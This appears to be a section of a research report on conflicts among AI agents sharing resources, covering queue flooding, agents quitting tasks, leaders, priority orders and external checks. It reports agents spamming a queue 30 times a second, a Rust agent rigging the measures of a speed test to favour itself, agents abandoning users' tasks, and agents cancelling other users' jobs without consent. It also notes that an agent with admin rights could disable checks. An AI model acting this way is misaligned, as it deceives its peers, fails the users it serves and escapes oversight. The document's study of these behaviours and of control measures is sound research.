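A lack of communication made conflict worse when agents competed for places in a queue. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

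Suppose a system accepts 10 jobs an hour and picks them at random from all the requests. If two agents send 100 requests each, each can expect 5 places. If one sends 900 instead, it can expect 9 places and the other 1. The other then has good reason to send 900 too, and each is back to 5 places, but the system has to handle nine times as many requests. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and agents that can't talk have no easy way to agree on a limit.

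Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' orders and how inclined they were to cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A fixed quota enforced by the queue itself would be more dependable. If the system ignored every request after an agent's first hundred, the agent would gain nothing by sending more.

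### Giving up on the task

An AI agent can leave a conflict simply by stopping work. In some of the fights over the backend, all but one of the agents did this rather than escalate further. This ended the fighting, but two users didn't get the rewrite they had asked for. An employee who resigns usually has another job to go to, but an agent with a single task has no outside option that would serve its user, so threatening to leave gives it little bargaining power. The remaining agent may benefit from the other's departure.

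In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents decided who should leave in a more orderly way, by agreeing to test the speed of the rewritten versions and let the winner take over the backend. The Rust agent reasoned that a speed test that looked fair would probably favour Rust, and it chose carefully which measures to propose. When Rust won, the agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted the result.

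The losing agents kept their word even though they could have kept fighting. That is encouraging, but it depended on Mythos 5's tendencies, and another model might have broken the agreement. The users had also never agreed to let a speed test decide. A user might have wanted TypeScript, however slow, because the company's staff already knew it.

In many of the truces, the agents took the better step of explaining the clash and asking a person to decide. This is closer to what Hirschman called voice than to exit. It delays the task, but it returns the choice to people who know why they wanted each language.

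Agents that yield too readily can do harm even when no conflict has begun. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Among the patients they failed, this happened to 75 per cent of those who gave all the details in one call and 57 per cent of those whose details arrived over several calls. Sonnet 5 agents were more likely to offer a waiting list, advice on self-care or a trip to the emergency department. These agents avoided taking another patient's place, but their own patients missed the care they needed that day.

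Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to act on relevant information from other callers, to make the booking before ending the call, and not to send urgent patients away with any alternative to a same-day visit. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5 teams. Both kinds of team did better than a coordinator in the original set-up, which scored 84.3 per cent with Opus 5 and 74.2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

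Sometimes an agent should give way, and its user may already have said so. Omar and Rosa had both told their agents that the work could wait. An agent with instructions like these can withdraw without abandoning its user. People who expect their agents to face competition could tell them in advance when to stop, what to ask for in return, and whom to inform.

### Leaders and agreed priorities

Putting one agent in charge is one way to settle disputes, but the results vary widely. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic told some groups that one agent was their "CEO" and that the rest should take assignments from it. Other groups had fixed roles, such as programming or testing, or were only told to form teams. The choice of structure made little difference, and all the games were bad.

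Paliskara and colleagues had much more success with leaders in the budget task. They added an agent that had no jobs of its own and told the others to follow its decisions. In some teams only this leader could change the jobs, while in others it could only advise. Both kinds of leader raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value per token used, teams of 4 and 8 did better than a coordinator.

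The comparison with the coordinator isn't quite fair. Every leader was told to put the budget where each token would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. The leaders' advantage may therefore have come partly from a clearer aim. That would also help explain why a CEO made so little difference to the games, since nobody had given it a simple measure of what makes a fantasy game good.

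A related set of scenarios makes it easier to separate the effect of a leader from the effect of a clear aim. Four users each wanted a correction to some software merged before a deadline, but automatic tests of the corrections had to run on one or two shared machines. Averaged over three scenarios, talking teams delivered 81 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 per cent for coordinators. In the hardest scenario, the four corrections needed 130 minutes on a single machine that was available for 105, so at least one had to miss the deadline. The researchers tried many arrangements:

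| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | 79% | 79% |
| **Talking team** | 65% | 55% |
| **Team with a leader but no guidance** | 38% | 44% |
| **Team with written principles but no leader** | 81% | 58% |
| **Team that knows the order of priority** | 97% | 67% |
| **Team that knows the order, and the last in line stands down** | 83% | 95% |
| **Team and leader that know the order** | 45% | 67% |
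| **Team and leader that know the order, and the leader drops the last in line** | 95% | 96% |

Some of these arrangements ran only four or five times, so small differences mean little. But a leader without guidance clearly did more harm than good. The best results came when the agents knew which corrections mattered most and, for Sonnet 5, also who had to give way. A published order of priority works like the rule in the hawk-dove game that intruders yield to owners. It doesn't need a leader as long as everyone knows and accepts their place.

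Someone still has to choose the order. In this case, a human release manager with authority over all four corrections chose it. Agents that belong to rival companies would have no such manager, and each company would want its own work to come first.

Agents sometimes create a hierarchy for themselves. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol that were told to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree near where they started. Food was scarce, and they set up written rules, permits and a record of rations. Whichever agent came first in the directory became the leader in practice, apparently because its position stood out. This was a single three-hour run with a shared goal, so it can't show that agents with clashing goals would do the same.

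### Rules that agents cannot change

Some restraints depend on software that checks an action before it takes effect. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases from the shared meals and trips in which a team had ignored a user's request. With no other change, the team honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of cases with Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent with Sonnet 5. Letting only one lead agent complete the order did not raise these rates.

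The researchers then made the ordering system refuse to complete an order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. The team of agents honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of cases with Opus 5 and 62.3 per cent with Sonnet 5. The check worked better than a leader because the problem was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. The check didn't force agents to do what the messages asked, and they still ignored many requests.

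A public log of who did what was less effective. In the budget task, any agent could cancel anyone's jobs, but the log would show who had done it. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank another user's jobs without agreement or notice, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The log may have discouraged some agents, but the experiment had no version without it for comparison.

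Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the agents were stopping less valuable work. So a rule that let agents cancel only their own jobs might protect users but waste more of the budget, unless someone also decided whose jobs should go first. The researchers used another language model to classify whether the agents had consented, and did not check its classifications against human judgements.

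A check restrains agents only if they can't remove it. The ordering system ran outside the agents' control, like the software that carried out the contracts in CoopEval. In the fight over the backend, an agent with full administrative rights could probably have switched off any check on the same machine. Martin describes a safer arrangement for the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. They had no internet access, and every request to the shared code and database had to pass through a gateway outside their machines. A separate program checked each command and file edit before it ran.

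Those agents were not in conflict, so their success doesn't show whether the gateway would have stopped one. In *Worse Together* and the backend experiment, every agent in a team also ran on the same model. Agents from different companies may find each other harder to predict, and their owners would first have to agree on who runs the gateway.
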